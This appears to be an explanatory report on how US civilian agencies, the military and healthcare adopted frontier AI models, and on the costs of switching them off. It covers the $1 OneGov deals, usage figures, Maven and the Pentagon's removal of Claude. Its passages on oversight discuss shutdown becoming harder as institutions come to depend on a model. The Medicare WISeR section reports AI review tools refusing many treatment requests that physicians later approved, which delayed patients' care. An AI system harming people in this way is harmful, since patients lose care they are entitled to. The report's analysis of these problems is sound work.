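# How fast government agencies and healthcare have adopted frontier AI, and what it costs to switch it off

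## What does it mean for an institution to depend on AI, and what does switching it off cost?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Public bodies, armed forces and clinics have adopted this kind of AI since 2025. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, offers them AI products at steep discounts through its OneGov programme. The Defense Department has put commercial models on its classified networks, where staff use them to analyse intelligence and help plan operations. Doctors have started using ambient scribes, software that records a visit and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to check and sign.

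Once an institution has arranged its work around such software, removing it can be disruptive and expensive. This matters for safety as well as for budgets, because some faults come to light only after launch. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) argues that testing before release will miss some dangerous behaviour, so developers must keep the power to restrict or withdraw a model afterwards. It also raises the concern that companies would grow less willing to use that power as customers came to depend on the model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, before much other software had grown around either product. But a hospital that has used a scribe for two years can respond to a fault by switching the scribe off only if it can manage without it.

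An organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to switch off an AI system but still not do it because it has no workable alternative, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. The remedies it lists are independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and a tested changeover procedure.

Cost is only one of the things that keep faulty systems running. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), treats stopping as an institutional practice rather than a red button. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that the analysis kept. Where someone could have stopped the system and nobody did, the missing element was usually legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. It was usually technical for physical harms and for agentic systems,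 which act on their own over many steps. These figures are rough because they rest on machine coding of incident reports. They also leave out a case that matters here, the owner who has both the authority and the technical means to stop a system but cannot bear the consequences.

### Access, active use and embedded use

Adoption comes in three depths, and most published figures describe the shallowest.

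Access means that staff may use a tool. In September 2026, GSA credited its AI agreements with expanding access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. In May, a GSA official had given a figure of 3.4 million for "availability", according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told FedScoop that it had over 1 million users across federal, state and local governments. Dividing one number by the other would not give a rate of use, because OpenAI's figure covers a single supplier and includes state and local staff, and the company did not explain how often a person must log in to count as a user.

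Active use means that staff do use the tool, while the work around it keeps its old shape. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for chatting with commercial models on unclassified work, offers an example. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that no team member may bring in a piece of work without running it through AI at least once. Another complained of having no way to connect other programs to GenAI.mil, build agents on it or bring it into an email inbox. If the platform vanished, these officials would lose time and a habit, and their offices would carry on much as before. (Some users may have got further: a Navy photograph with the same article shows the GenAI.mil task force training sailors to build agents.)

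Embedded use means that somebody has built a work process around the tool. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which armed forces use for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and workflows built with a coding tool from Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven to run it on another model, according to a source in Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report. An institution can also embed a tool without writing code, as when a clinic shortens its appointments because software now drafts the notes.

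Headline counts tend to measure access because a buyer knows how many people its contracts cover. The supplier or each agency holds the login records, and counting embedded uses would require asking each office what would break without the AI. Embedded use can also involve very few people, since one automated step may feed thousands of decisions without anybody opening a chat window. Even a count of active users is therefore a poor guide to what removal would cost.

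### Model swap, supplier removal, capability withdrawal

"Switching off AI" can mean three different things. In a model swap, an institution replaces one model with another and keeps its AI-based process running. In a supplier removal, it stops using all of one company's models and replaces them with other companies' models. The main example is the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, which the department described as complete in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. In a capability withdrawal, the institution stops using any AI for a task, and people or older software must do the work.

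An institution does not always choose when to stop using a model. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its newest models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore full service until 1 July. Suppliers also routinely retire old models, which forces every customer using them to switch.

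The best numbers on switching come from those routine retirements. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, the site where developers share code, for changes made after OpenAI, Anthropic or Google announced the end of a model. The median number of added lines was six for applications that only send the model a prompt, 63 for those in which the model calls tools or acts as an agent, and 155 for those that fetch documents for it to read. It was 693 where developers had fine-tuned the old model (trained it further on their own data), because that training does not carry over to a new one.

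The six-line figure is a poor guide to the work a ministry would face if it had to drop a supplier. Only 8% of the migrations that named a destination went to a different company. The sample consists of public code, much of it from small projects with no security office to satisfy. Counting lines of code also leaves out the work of testing, and fewer than one in twenty commit messages (the notes that developers attach to each change) mentioned any systematic test of whether the new model did the job as well as the old one.

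Developers can take months to make a change that takes an hour to write. The same study estimates that 82% of the migrations came after the old model had been shut off. Only 9% of those late migrations came within a week of the shutdown, and 55% within three months. Kim concludes that a retired model typically leaves an application broken for weeks. That may overstate the disruption, since human coders classed only 40% of the late changes as repairs to a live service, and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a breakdown.

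The opposite error also occurs. When a hospital loses its computers and staff fall back on paper, the damage is useful evidence about capability withdrawal but very weak evidence about a planned weekend move from one scribe company to another. A single order can also involve both types. After the Pentagon's decision on Claude, one official told Reuters that some staff were querying large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. The order formally removed a supplier, but for those staff it was temporarily a capability withdrawal.

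### The parts of the cost

The switch-off cost is everything an institution and the people who rely on it lose through a withdrawal. It has four ingredients:

C = T + L × D + H

T is one-off transition work: new contracts and approvals, rewritten prompts, tests and training. Even replacing one model with another requires some of this work. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) comes from a company that runs over a dozen products on language models and must replace a retired model roughly every 12 months. Prompts written for the old model don't give a fair test of a possible replacement, so for each product the engineers have to adapt the prompts and test them together with the new model before the old one becomes unavailable.

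L is the value of the output lost per day, compared with what the institution produced while the AI was running. D is the number of days until a substitute performs as well. Because the two multiply, a small daily loss that lasts can swamp everything else. Take an invented agency with 1,000 staff who each save 20 minutes a day with an AI tool, at a labour cost of $60 an hour. L is then $20,000 per working day. Suppose the changeover costs $300,000. If staff regain their old speed in five days, the total is $400,000 and most of it is T. If they need 250 working days, the lost output alone comes to $5 million. (The formula treats the daily loss as constant. In practice it shrinks as people adjust, so L is best read as an average.)

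D continues after the substitute arrives. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir described changing models on a classified network as simple, but users have spent months learning which of the old model's answers need a second look. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former Pentagon official, expects them to keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Behavioural lock-in, a reluctance to change tools because people have built habits and stored work in them, slows the switch further, even where the technical change is easy. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, told a webinar "I would weep" if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects.

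Notice shortens D. Anthropic retired its models on 60 to 114 days' notice, and Kim found that about nine in ten migrations from them came after the shutdown. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its services, 13% of migrations came after the shutdown. Leaving that service required developers to rewrite code rather than just change a model name, which may have pushed them to plan ahead, so the longer notice probably does not explain the whole gap.

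In a capability withdrawal, D may have no natural end. If people without AI never match the earlier output, the loss continues indefinitely, so an estimate needs a stated time horizon. Staff may also have lost skills while they relied on AI. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) offers a mathematical model in which skills handed over to AI do not come back along the same path they were lost. In its simulations, doing a fifth of all tasks without AI preserved far more of the skill. These are model predictions, not measurements of real offices. The worry is still reasonable, because how quickly a clinic can go back to writing its own notes depends on how many of its clinicians have done so recently.

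H is harm to third parties who rely on the service, such as a patient whose appointment is cancelled or a claimant whose payment arrives late. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a sudden shutdown could cause deaths in certain industries. They advised developers to agree in advance with safety-critical customers on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. Some damage also remains after the system is gone. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that ending a contract does not by itself undo biased decisions or remove the dependencies that a model leaves in an organisation's routines.

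Of the four, institutions usually know only T, and only the part of it they are invoiced for. To measure L, they would need to know how much work people did with and without the tool, but few offices measured this work before they bought it. Nobody knows D until it is over. H falls on outsiders and seldom appears in any account. A published cost of switching is therefore normally a lower bound on the full cost.

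C also leaves out the harm of keeping a faulty system on, which the owner has to weigh against the cost of switching it off. Much of that harm also falls on outsiders. An owner who considers only its own losses will count T and L × D in full but little of the damage from the fault, which is a reason to expect institutions to keep bad systems too long.

### Why approvals and patient records slow a replacement

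Security authorisation is the formal approval a system needs before it may handle government data at a given level of sensitivity. In US agencies, assessors test the system's defences, and a senior official then signs to accept the remaining risk. The approval covers a particular system in a particular setting, so permission to handle public documents does not extend to secret ones, and a new supplier's model needs its own approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing military system could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

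These are experienced people's guesses, and a determined buyer can switch faster than they suggest. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters including Vincent that about 90% of the move to other suppliers was done by September 2026, six months after the order against Claude. An agency can also get a second supplier approved before it needs one. Michael called the Pentagon's earlier reliance on a single model a mistake.

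An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a hospital or clinic keeps patients' records, orders and notes. Prescriptions, test results and bills commonly pass through it. To replace an EHR, a hospital has to move years of records, reconnect its laboratories and pharmacies, and retrain nearly everyone who treats patients. An ambient scribe, which drafts visit notes, is much easier to replace, but its drafts have to end up in the EHR. If clinicians paste them in by hand, the hospital can switch to almost any other scribe. If the scribe is connected directly to the EHR, a new one needs a new connection, and the hospital may be limited to scribes that the EHR vendor supports.

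### Political protection

None of this determines whether a system will be withdrawn. Political protection is the power of people other than the system's manager to prevent, delay or reverse its withdrawal. A legislature may forbid an agency to close a service, a court may suspend the order, and staff may be slow to carry it out. This power doesn't necessarily increase with C, the cost of switching the system off. A benefits chatbot that hardly anyone uses would cost almost nothing to switch off, but a minister who personally launched it could keep it running for years. The Pentagon, by contrast, pushed Claude out despite warnings from contractors and some of its own staff about lost productivity.

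Cost and protection are easy to confuse because both cause delay. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff there were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to build workflows. Extra engineers and a good substitute would have shortened that delay. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slow, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Engineering help would not have changed that bet, which made sense only because people higher up could reverse the order. One way to tell cost from protection is to ask whether the delay would end if somebody else paid all of C.

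The Pentagon's rules distinguished fairly well between the cost of removing AI and the authority to grant exemptions. The memo reported in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* allowed exemptions only for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative", which is a test of cost, and gave one official the power to grant them.

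## How fast have civilian governments taken up frontier models?

US civilian agencies went from scattered pilots to offering frontier models across whole departments in about a year. Use has grown more slowly. In Gallup's survey, about one in five public-sector workers used AI frequently at the end of 2025. Mostly, no one has counted how often AI is embedded in agencies' work, but some agencies have started connecting chatbots to their own records, and Medicare is testing AI in decisions about what it will pay for.

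### The one-dollar deals

Federal agencies used to buy most commercial software through resellers, which negotiated separately with each agency. GSA launched OneGov in April 2025 to replace those deals with standard prices and terms agreed directly with software makers. Within about a year the programme covered nearly two dozen companies, according to MeriTalk (2026). Agencies order through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, and most AI sales still go through a reseller.

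The AI offers came within weeks of each other. In early August 2025 GSA put ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini on the schedule. A day later it announced that agencies could have ChatGPT for $1, according to Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year*. Claude followed on 12 August, also for $1, and then Gemini for $0.47.

The $1 fee covered a whole agency, according to GSA's own announcements, although some reports described it as a price per user. GSA offered every participating agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, for $1. The Claude offer in GSA (2025) was also "$1 Per Agency", ran for up to a year and extended to Congress and the courts. GSA priced Google's package, which included a tool for staff to build their own AI agents, at $0.47 per agency. Under each offer, a department with 100,000 staff paid the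 same as a commission with 100. FedScoop reported that, according to the reseller's page for Gemini, customers would have to renew at a price per user.

The one-dollar price removed a delay as well as an expense. Agencies start preparing a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which makes it hard to plan for a technology that changes every few months. They don't need to plan a one-dollar purchase that far ahead.

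The deals did less about security approval. GSA's *Buy SI* (the agency now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write AI) tells buyers that a cloud supplier must have passed the government's shared security review, known as FedRAMP, or be going through it. GSA also tells them to consult their own security teams about authorisation, and recommends building on other agencies' existing approvals. Reusing approvals suits an unclassified chatbot that many agencies use in the same way. It helps less once an agency connects the model to its own databases, because that connection is specific to the agency.

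Wakeman (2025), in *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Ask Sage, a company that helps organisations navigate AI products, had filed two protests with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional audit body, which also hears federal contract disputes. Ask Sage claimed that the agreements failed federal security requirements, bypassed competition rules and would lock agencies in. The company had business to lose, so its complaint is weak evidence that lock-in would happen, but it shows that someone had formally raised the risk within weeks of the first deal. By late November 2026, GSA's price list had replaced the flat fee for ChatGPT and Claude with discounts on usage, while Gemini still cost $0.47 per agency.

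### Available to 3.4 million, used by fewer

Along with its figure of 3.4 million people, GSA reported in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders under the AI offers. The executive branch employs a little over two million civilians, so the 3.4 million must include military personnel or contractors, or count some people more than once. Even in the armed forces, more people had access to AI than used it. Fortune (2026) reported that fewer than half of the Defense Department's employees were using it in June 2026.

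More than three-quarters of the 24 largest federal agencies had each deployed at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, according to a White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) official cited in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. At least 190,000 employees therefore had access. The true number was certainly higher, but these figures count employees with access, not how many used the chatbots.

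Anthropic's figures are as hard to interpret as OpenAI's count of a million users. In *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), published in late October, Anthropic claimed about 500 federal, state and local government organisations as users. It also reported that weekly active users of Claude for Government had grown about eightfold since February, a period that includes the administration's order to agencies to stop using Claude. Usage across federal civilian agencies, it said, had grown about 20-fold in a year. Anthropic published no starting number for either, so the eightfold rise could be from 1,000 users to 8,000 or from 50,000 to 400,000. The one-year comparison also begins about two months after the $1 offer, when few agencies would have had time to start using Claude.

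GSA has better evidence about its own staff. Its evaluation office grouped employees by how often they used GSA chat, the agency's in-house chatbot. GSA reported that 24% of employees were in a group that had tried the tool at least once and 9% were in a group that used it weekly, with a separate category for "power" users. The weekly group supplied 22% of the responses to the office's staff survey. People who use a chatbot are more likely to answer questions about it, so savings that agencies estimate from staff surveys are likely to be too high for the workforce as a whole unless the agencies correct for who replied.

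In the same survey, some people who never used GSA chat avoided generative AI (software that produces text, images or code), most often saying it wasn't useful for their work. Others used a different AI tool instead. Login records from an official platform can therefore miss AI use elsewhere, which makes them an incomplete guide to dependence on AI.

Gallup has the broadest independent measure. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* (Makridis) reports that 43% of public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, up from 28% in mid-2024 and 17% in mid-2023. Only 21% used it daily or several times a week. Private-sector workers were slightly less likely to use AI at all (41%) but more likely to use it frequently (25%). The survey covers state as well as federal workers and counts AI tools beyond frontier models. It also predates much of the OneGov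 rollout, so the federal figure may well be higher by now.

Managers seem to influence AI use more than licences do. Within public organisations that had adopted AI, 65% of employees whose managers actively supported it were frequent users, against 37% where support was weak. The causation could run partly the other way, since managers may encourage a tool their teams already like. Still, two agencies with identical contracts can end up relying on AI for very different amounts of work.

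### What the federal inventories count

Every year civilian agencies must list their uses of AI for OMB, which publishes a combined inventory. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries.

Estimates of the growth in reported federal AI use cases from 2024 to 2025 differ because they use different 2024 totals. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the rise at 105%, using a 2024 total of 1,757, which appears to be an early, incomplete count. FedScoop and Brookings put the rise at about 70%. OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) had 2,133 entries by late January 2025, which gives an increase of 69%.

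Even 69% overstates how much agencies' use of AI grew. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the jump reflected a change in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research projects, with no major change in use. Without NASA, the total rises from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51%. The Energy Department's entries more than quadrupled, and its totals have shifted before when the definition of research changed. Underlying growth was probably below 50%.

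Among the listed systems for which agencies gave a stage, nearly 60% were pilots or had not reached deployment, according to Brookings. Agencies marked about 9% as retired, whether or not they had ever been deployed. Veterans Affairs (VA) alone retired 72 of its 367 entries and had 138 in active deployment, MeriTalk reported. Government withdraws AI quite often, but the VA's "retired" label covers projects whose "development and/or use" had stopped, so some of the 72 may never have had users.

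The inventory is a particularly poor measure of frontier model use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it impracticable to list every use of off-the-shelf commercial AI and lets agencies report those uses in consolidated form. A chatbot that a whole department uses every day may therefore add less to the total than a few laboratory experiments. Government Executive counted 102 individual entries that used a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 that used Claude. The descriptions are typically a single sentence, as Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) complains, so they are little help in judging how much depends on each system.

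Generative AI uses listed by 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). More than half of the 282 were still plans or unfinished projects, with 84 at the stage of a documented need and 75 in acquisition or development. About 61% of the listed uses were for internal support, such as improving written communications or finding information. The ninefold increase came before the first OneGov deal. The discounts of August 2025 sped up adoption that had already begun, so they don't account for all the growth since.

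Brookings reports that, among entries that specify who built the system, contractors helped build 72% of those in full deployment, while projects not yet deployed were split roughly evenly between contractors and in-house teams. Agencies can often build a prototype themselves but seem to need outside firms to put it into service. If so, the people who know how to replace a working system often work outside the agency that depends on it, which may raise the cost of switching.

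### Chatbots for whole departments

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported in its AI strategy that it had made ChatGPT available to everyone in the department, and claimed to have led the federal government in doing so. Some of those people may not need it for their work.

The State Department started earlier and has published more. It introduced its own chatbot, StateChat, in 2024. About 3,000 people tested it before the department opened it to a workforce of roughly 100,000, according to PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. By June 2026 it had more than 62,000 users, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook* (2026). That is about 62% of staff. The "98% adoption" figure often quoted with the user count is the share of diplomatic posts where the tool is in use.

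How much those users rely on StateChat is less certain. The Technology Modernization Fund, which helped pay for it, reports that users save an average of two hours a week and projects a total saving of nearly 2 million hours in 2026. If all 62,000 users saved two hours in each of 46 working weeks, the total would be about 5.7 million hours. Roughly 22,000 people saving time at that rate would match the projection. The fund may have been cautious, or only about a third of the people with accounts may be regular users, which would be closer to the pattern at GSA and in Gallup's survey.

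The VA offers its own chatbot, VA GPT, to all employees, and more than 95,000 had signed up by early 2026. Users reported saving two to three hours a week. Staff also use it in patient care. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that 79 of the 135 prompts staff had shared in a library were clinical. Drafting notes and summarising a patient's care were the most common tasks in a sample of them.

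The inspectors found no way to measure how widely staff used VA GPT and Copilot for clinical care. The department also could not identify AI-generated text in medical records afterwards, so it could not readily trace a pattern of errors back to the software. If VA had to withdraw one of these tools, it could list the people with accounts but not the clinics that depended on it, and it would have trouble finding the notes to recheck. The department's health leadership agreed to bring AI-related risks into its existing patient safety programmes.

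The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, has moved furthest towards embedded use. It launched an internal assistant called Elsa in mid-2025, and by the end of the year the agency claimed, based on internal data, that more than 70% of staff used it voluntarily. That figure is high for this field, but it is less informative because the agency did not report how often staff used Elsa.

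A later upgrade matters more than the percentage because it makes Elsa harder to remove. FDA merged more than 40 sources of application and submission data into one platform and began connecting Elsa to it, so that staff can query the data and build workflows without uploading documents into each chat. "Elsa sits on top of our data," FDA's chief AI officer said in the announcement, and he expects the assistant to become the main way into the agency's systems. Removing Elsa in its first form would have left reviewers without a drafting aid. Once staff have built workflows on the combined platform, a replacement will need the same connections and permissions, and somebody will have to test each workflow again. FDA could limit the disruption by maintaining an ordinary search interface to the same data.

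### When software helps decide a case

An office chatbot can end up making decisions even if nobody commissioned it for that purpose. Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the State Department told staff it would use StateChat to pick the members of its Foreign Service Selection Boards, which decide on promotions. The board members would still judge the candidates, but an error in selecting them could affect careers, and an officer passed over for promotion would have reason to ask how the chatbot chose the board.

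Federal policy tries to catch such cases by requiring testing, human oversight and other safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 entries for 2025 as high-impact, including 215 at VA. Critics find the definition too narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it is hard to tell whether an AI output was the principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it was part of the process.

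The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) classified its ambient scribe as high-impact, but not VA GPT or Copilot Chat, although clinicians were using both to draft notes. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed individual users' responsibility. The VA Office of Inspector General recommended that the department evaluate the chat tools as high-impact too.

Agencies had until April 2026 to bring certain high-impact systems into line with the required safeguards or stop using them. FedScoop found that several agencies edited their inventories around that deadline, and some removed the high-impact label from particular entries. Some of those changes may have been honest corrections, but removing the label also exempts a system from the rule, and it takes far less work than adding the safeguards or shutting the system down. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed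 high-impact entries lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, offers the clearest example of AI in decisions about individuals. Its WISeR pilot uses private health-technology companies with AI tools to review requests for prior authorisation, meaning approval for a treatment before the insurer agrees to pay. The pilot covers selected services in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The companies' software need not be a frontier model, but WISeR is relevant because it uses AI in decisions about patients' care and started quickly. The government announced the pilot in late June 2025 and began it six months later, according to Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to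 Care for Americans*.

The early record is poor, though incomplete. Technical problems delayed the pilot's start from 1 to 15 January 2026. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first, rising to 84% after physicians reviewed the refusals, according to Washington Post figures cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. This suggests that the first pass refused many requests that a doctor would approve. Records obtained by the digital-rights group EFF show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them refused more than it approved. Nearly 100 patients of the University of Washington's medical system were waiting for epidural injections because of WISeR delays earlier in the year, according to a report by a senator's staff cited in KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push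 Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. That report drew on hospital association data, so it represents the providers' side. Refusal counts alone can't show how many of the treatments were unnecessary, which is what the pilot is meant to find out.

In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, KFF expected WISeR to have a modest effect in its first year because the chosen services account for little of Medicare's spending and few patients use them.

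WISeR suggests that AI close to decisions is not always the most harmful kind to remove. According to the Senate office's report, patients now face delays and refusals that did not exist before the pilot. If Medicare ended it, doctors could go back to treating patients without seeking approval first. Medicare would lose whatever it saves on unneeded treatment, and the contractors would lose business, but the people who rely on Medicare might benefit. This would change if Medicare cut its other checks on spending because WISeR was there, or if AI review replaced human reviewers in an existing process.

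### Compared with the move to the cloud

Chatbots appear to have spread through federal agencies many times faster than cloud services, the last comparable change in federal computing. Cloud services let agencies rent computing over the internet instead of running it on their own machines. The White House adopted a "Cloud First" policy at the end of 2010. In 2014, GAO reported that seven large agencies it examined had raised the cloud's share of their technology budgets from 1% to 2% between fiscal years 2012 and 2014.

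That comparison is only partly fair, because cloud adoption is measured by spending and chatbot adoption by headcount. A chatbot for $1 per agency would be a tiny share of any budget, however many people used it. The work is also different, since moving to the cloud meant transferring existing databases and applications, whereas giving staff a chatbot means opening accounts and training people. FDA's work with Elsa is closer to a cloud migration, and few agencies have got that far.

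Another difference, according to Brookings, is that agencies had several years to plan, test and expand their use of earlier technologies, with some confidence that the product would stay much the same, whereas an AI pilot may be obsolete before it reaches the whole organisation. Agencies therefore have reason to skip the slow evaluation in which they would have learned what the tool was worth and what they would lose without it.

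### Britain, Australia and the foreign supplier

Britain tested before it bought at scale, and its two best-known evaluations had conflicting results. Between October and December 2024, 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs. According to the Government Digital Service's June 2025 report, they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% said they would not want to go back to working without it. That suggests behavioural lock-in had begun within three months, though the evidence is only what users said they wanted.

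The Department for Business and Trade ran its own evaluation over the same months with 1,000 licences, and examined users' work as well as asking them about it. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than colleagues without it, though the time saved on emails was tiny. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis in Excel, and produced PowerPoint slides faster but to a lower standard. On average they used Copilot a little more than once per working day. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had led to higher productivity.

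Both results can be true, because someone may save 20 minutes on a summary and spend them on something that no manager counts. But users' own estimates put L, the output lost per day if the tool went away, at about 26 minutes each, while the department's evidence suggests it could be close to nothing. The second study deserves more weight because it compared work with and without Copilot, although it observed few tasks and many of its testers were volunteers. Both studies date from late 2024, and the underlying models have improved greatly since.

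Australia ran its trial earlier, in the first half of 2024, when more than 7,600 public servants in over 60 agencies used Copilot. Its Digital Transformation Agency found that only about a third used it daily, but 86% wanted to keep it. This gap fits the British finding and suggests that if the tool were withdrawn, complaints would be a poor measure of the work lost.

Britain also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI and Google that July. These set out areas for cooperation and are not purchase contracts, so they add little to a count of adoption. They do show that the government expects to get its models from these three companies, all of them American.

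A government outside the United States can also lose a system through a US decision that its own officials cannot control. A US order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers. The US government could lift that restriction, but a British department could only ask it to. A second American supplier would protect the department against one company's failure or a price rise, but much less against a rule covering all American companies. To protect against such a rule, the government would need a model it can run on its own computers and staff who have already tested it on the department's work.

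## How did frontier models get into military systems?

The US armed forces adopted frontier models in the opposite order from civilian agencies. Most civilian agencies began with a general chatbot, and few have connected it to their own data. The Defense Department began adding Claude to Maven, its classified intelligence and targeting software, in late 2024. A year later, it gave its whole workforce an official frontier chatbot through the GenAI.mil platform. Tens of thousands of people now use Maven. About two million use GenAI.mil in a week, most of them probably lightly.

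### From one partnership to four contracts

The Pentagon set up a task force in 2023 to find safe uses for language models. By late 2025 the military had several chatbots, including NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, but the services had no common approach to them, according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*.

Claude reached the military by a different route. In November 2024 Palantir, the data-analysis company that builds Maven, announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks through its own software, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS. These networks have no connection to the public internet, so a company cannot offer the military its usual online service. Someone has to install the model inside the network and get it approved there. Palantir already worked on Maven, which probably spared Anthropic much of that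 effort. Claude became the first frontier model approved for classified military networks, and officials described its adoption as strong in the Reuters report that Air Force Times also carried.

The Pentagon's large contracts with the model makers came after AI models were already embedded in its systems. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the maker of Grok, to develop agentic workflows for the department (CDAO, 2025). Each award had a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, so the $800 million total is a poor measure of how much the military used the models. The same announcement mentioned that AI models were already embedded in Maven and in Advana, the department's main analytics platform.

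The Pentagon now had four suppliers, but only Anthropic's models ran in Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later explained that he couldn't easily turn on other models because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, said flexible contracts had cut the time needed to choose a vendor from months to less than ten days, but getting from an announcement to permission to operate could still take 18 months. This delay can leave a department dependent on one company months after it has signed up four.

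*Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that Claude was a working part of many military and national security platforms by early 2026. Contractors could avoid relying on it alone. Lockheed Martin told O'Brien and Toropin that it did not depend on a single model supplier for any part of its work, though it had an obvious interest in reassuring its biggest customer. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the company's limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

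### How Maven works, step by step

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to bring AI to combat units. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The part of the programme that staff use directly is the Maven Smart System, which puts intelligence, maps and strike planning into one interface.

The platform first collects data. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources with it, according to reporting that CSIS cites. The sources can include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Before Maven, analysts moved between separate systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, estimated that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

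Next, computer-vision models search the video and satellite pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. These models specialise in recognising objects in images and are separate from Claude. An analyst then confirms or rejects each target.

Palantir software called AIP connects the language model to Maven's data and tools. In one tool, staff upload documents and ask questions about them. In another, they set up assistants that draw on a particular command's information. A third lets people who can't program build automated functions that call the model. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models could find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections, help analysts work out what an enemy intends, and suggest responses.

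The models mostly produce text. Officials often used them for one-page briefs that went up the chain of command, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. The report's sources also described analysts feeding visual data to Claude and other models to identify possible targets. Maven also has a language-model tool for checking the rules on which intelligence the United States may share with which ally.

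If an officer decides to strike, the platform ranks the available aircraft or other weapons by time to target, distance and fuel. The officer picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

How far AI shapes the choice of targets is disputed. In June 2026 Michael said that specialists drew up target lists "independent of AI" and that AI helped to decide when to strike (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). But three people familiar with Maven said it provided real-time targeting and ranked targets by priority, according to a press report summarised in OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*. Both accounts could be true if Michael meant lists prepared before a campaign and the others meant targets that appeared during it. However, Pentagon demonstrations show a user starting from a target that AI has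 detected, so Michael's description can't cover everything Maven does.

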